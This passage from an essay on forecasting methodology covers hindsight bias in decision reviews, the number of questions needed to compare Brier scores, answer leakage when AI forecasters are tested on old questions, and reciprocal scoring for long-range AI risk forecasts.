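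Taking the outcome off the page seemed to help more. When the same people answered again straight afterwards without it, their average fell from 59% to 49%. They may have been guessing what the researchers wanted, since they knew what hindsight bias looked like. But a difference remained two weeks later, when the average was 54% for stories they had last judged without the outcome on the page and 63% for stories they had last judged with it.

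Reviewers can be made to commit to a judgement before they learn the result. Someone other than the reviewer first collects every document that existed on the day of the decision. This person should follow a fixed rule, such as copying the whole project folder as it stood that day, because without such a rule someone who knows the outcome will tend to pick the warnings that came true. The reviewer reads the file, writes down what probability she would have given, and rates the decision. She then learns what happened. She may change her rating, but she has to say what the result revealed about the decision, for example that nobody was monitoring a test.

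Even if a file omits the outcome, a reviewer may be able to infer it from how the file was selected. If a laboratory reviews only decisions that went badly, she knows the outcome before she starts reading. Suppose that 5 of a laboratory's 100 tests go wrong. If she reviews those 5 along with 5 successful ones, she knows that each file has a 50% chance of ending badly, when the true rate is 5%. A random sample of 20 tests would avoid this problem, but there is a 32% chance that it would contain none of the failures. The laboratory probably has to accept that its selection will reveal something about the outcomes, and it can hide very little about a famous incident such as the attack on Hugging Face.

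Reviewers should also score many forecasts together, and they may need more than they expect. Suppose one forecaster gives 20% to every event in a series and another gives 35%, and the events really do have a 20% chance. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by 0.0225 on average. But on a single question the difference between them varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.12. For the lead to be twice its standard error, the number of independent questions has to be about

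$$n = \left(\frac{2\times 0.12}{0.0225}\right)^2 \approx 114$$

Many AI forecasters have a record of only ten or twenty questions, which is too few to show reliably whether someone who says 20% is more accurate than someone who says 35%.

### Testing AI forecasters on old questions

Researchers who test AI systems as forecasters also have to keep the outcome hidden from the forecaster. They would like to use old questions, because they can score the forecasts immediately, but the outcome may be in the model's training data or turn up when the model searches the web. Alur and colleagues call this problem foreknowledge bias.

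Researchers can largely avoid the first problem by choosing questions that were settled after the model's training data ends. The second is harder to avoid. Suppose a model has to forecast, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A harmless-looking search for "Google stock price analysis" may return an article that states the answer, even if the researchers tell the search engine to exclude pages published after July, because it is hard to establish when a page was written or last updated.

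Alur and colleagues had another AI model read the search results and flag anything that seemed to come from after the forecast date. They then checked 502 of its judgements by hand. Only 16 of the 81 results it had flagged were real leaks, and it had missed 9 leaks among the 421 it had passed. They estimated from this that about 1.65% of all search results contained later information. That looks low, because the missed leaks alone were 2.1% of the results the model had passed, although the two figures may count different things.

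They also tried to estimate how much the leaks had improved the system's score. Its Brier score was 0.1159 before any correction and 0.1161 after they removed every flagged response, including the many false alarms. In what they called the worst case, they replaced the system's forecast with 50% on any question with at least five flags, and the score was 0.1166. Their summary of the results instead describes this as replacing the forecast on every flagged question. They concluded that foreknowledge had made no material difference.

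Their conclusion is probably right, but the worst case was fairly mild. On a test of about 500 questions, replacing the forecast on three average questions would raise the score by roughly as much. Neither check covers leaks that the model missed. Small leaks could also matter for close comparisons. The complete system scored 0.1076 against 0.1110 for human superforecasters, and perfect scores on 3% of the questions would account for that lead. Alur and colleagues claim only that the two are statistically indistinguishable.

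Questions about the future avoid the problem, because no web page can contain an answer that doesn't exist yet. In August 2025 Alur and colleagues ran the system on prediction markets that were still open. On the 64 that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.1002 and the market prices scored 0.1111. This is good evidence that the system's skill did not come only from leaked answers. But 64 questions were too few to show that it was better than the market, and all of them closed within days, so they provide little evidence about the system's forecasts for the 2030s.

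### Poor questions and slow scores

Keeping careful records doesn't make up for a badly chosen question. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, an essay by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, lists several reasons why good questions about AI are hard to write. Sempere mentions a colleague who knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Even "leading lab" has to be defined, and Sempere's group took it to mean a laboratory that had, within the past two years, trained a model using at least a hundredth as much computation as the largest training run up to that time. This definition is precise, but it requires someone to keep track of the largest training run for years afterwards. Sempere also complains that most questions about AI are not tied to any decision, so even an accurate answer may be of little use.

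Forecasts also take a long time to score, and for rare disasters the scores barely distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who says 0% every year will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. There is a 36% chance that it won't happen in 50 years, in which case the person who said 0% will have a perfect score. If it happens exactly once in that time, that person's average Brier score is 0.0200, and the person who said 2% gets 0.0196. The difference is tiny, although the person who said 0% would have advised against every precaution.

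A forecast can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts. A precaution that works can then make the warning that prompted it look exaggerated, as with the Y2K repairs. A laboratory could ask for the probability of an accident if it took no precautions, but once it has taken them, nobody can check that forecast against what happened.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring as a way to get faster feedback. Organisers divide excellent forecasters at random into teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. A team can learn within days how well it predicted the other team's view of a risk in 2050. The idea is that if forecasters expect the other team to be thoughtful, their best guess about its answer is also their best guess about the truth.

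Under reciprocal scoring, two teams can agree and both be wrong. If both have read that a survey put HLMI at 2047, each may predict that the other will stay close to 2047, and both will score well whatever the evidence supports. The method could therefore reward anchoring on a published number. Karger and colleagues recognise that agreement is only a substitute for accuracy, and say that people should trust it only where it also helps predict things they can check. They suggest pairing reciprocal scoring with questions about early signs that will be settled within a few years.

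Hardly any of the evidence for these methods comes from forecasts about AI. The Good Judgment Project asked about politics and economics, and the training experiments used general tests of bias. The organisers of an annual AI survey could fill part of this gap fairly cheaply by giving a random half of their forecasters an hour of training and comparing the two halves at the end of the year. They would need many more questions than such surveys usually ask, and the questions would have to be less closely related to each other than questions about benchmark scores.
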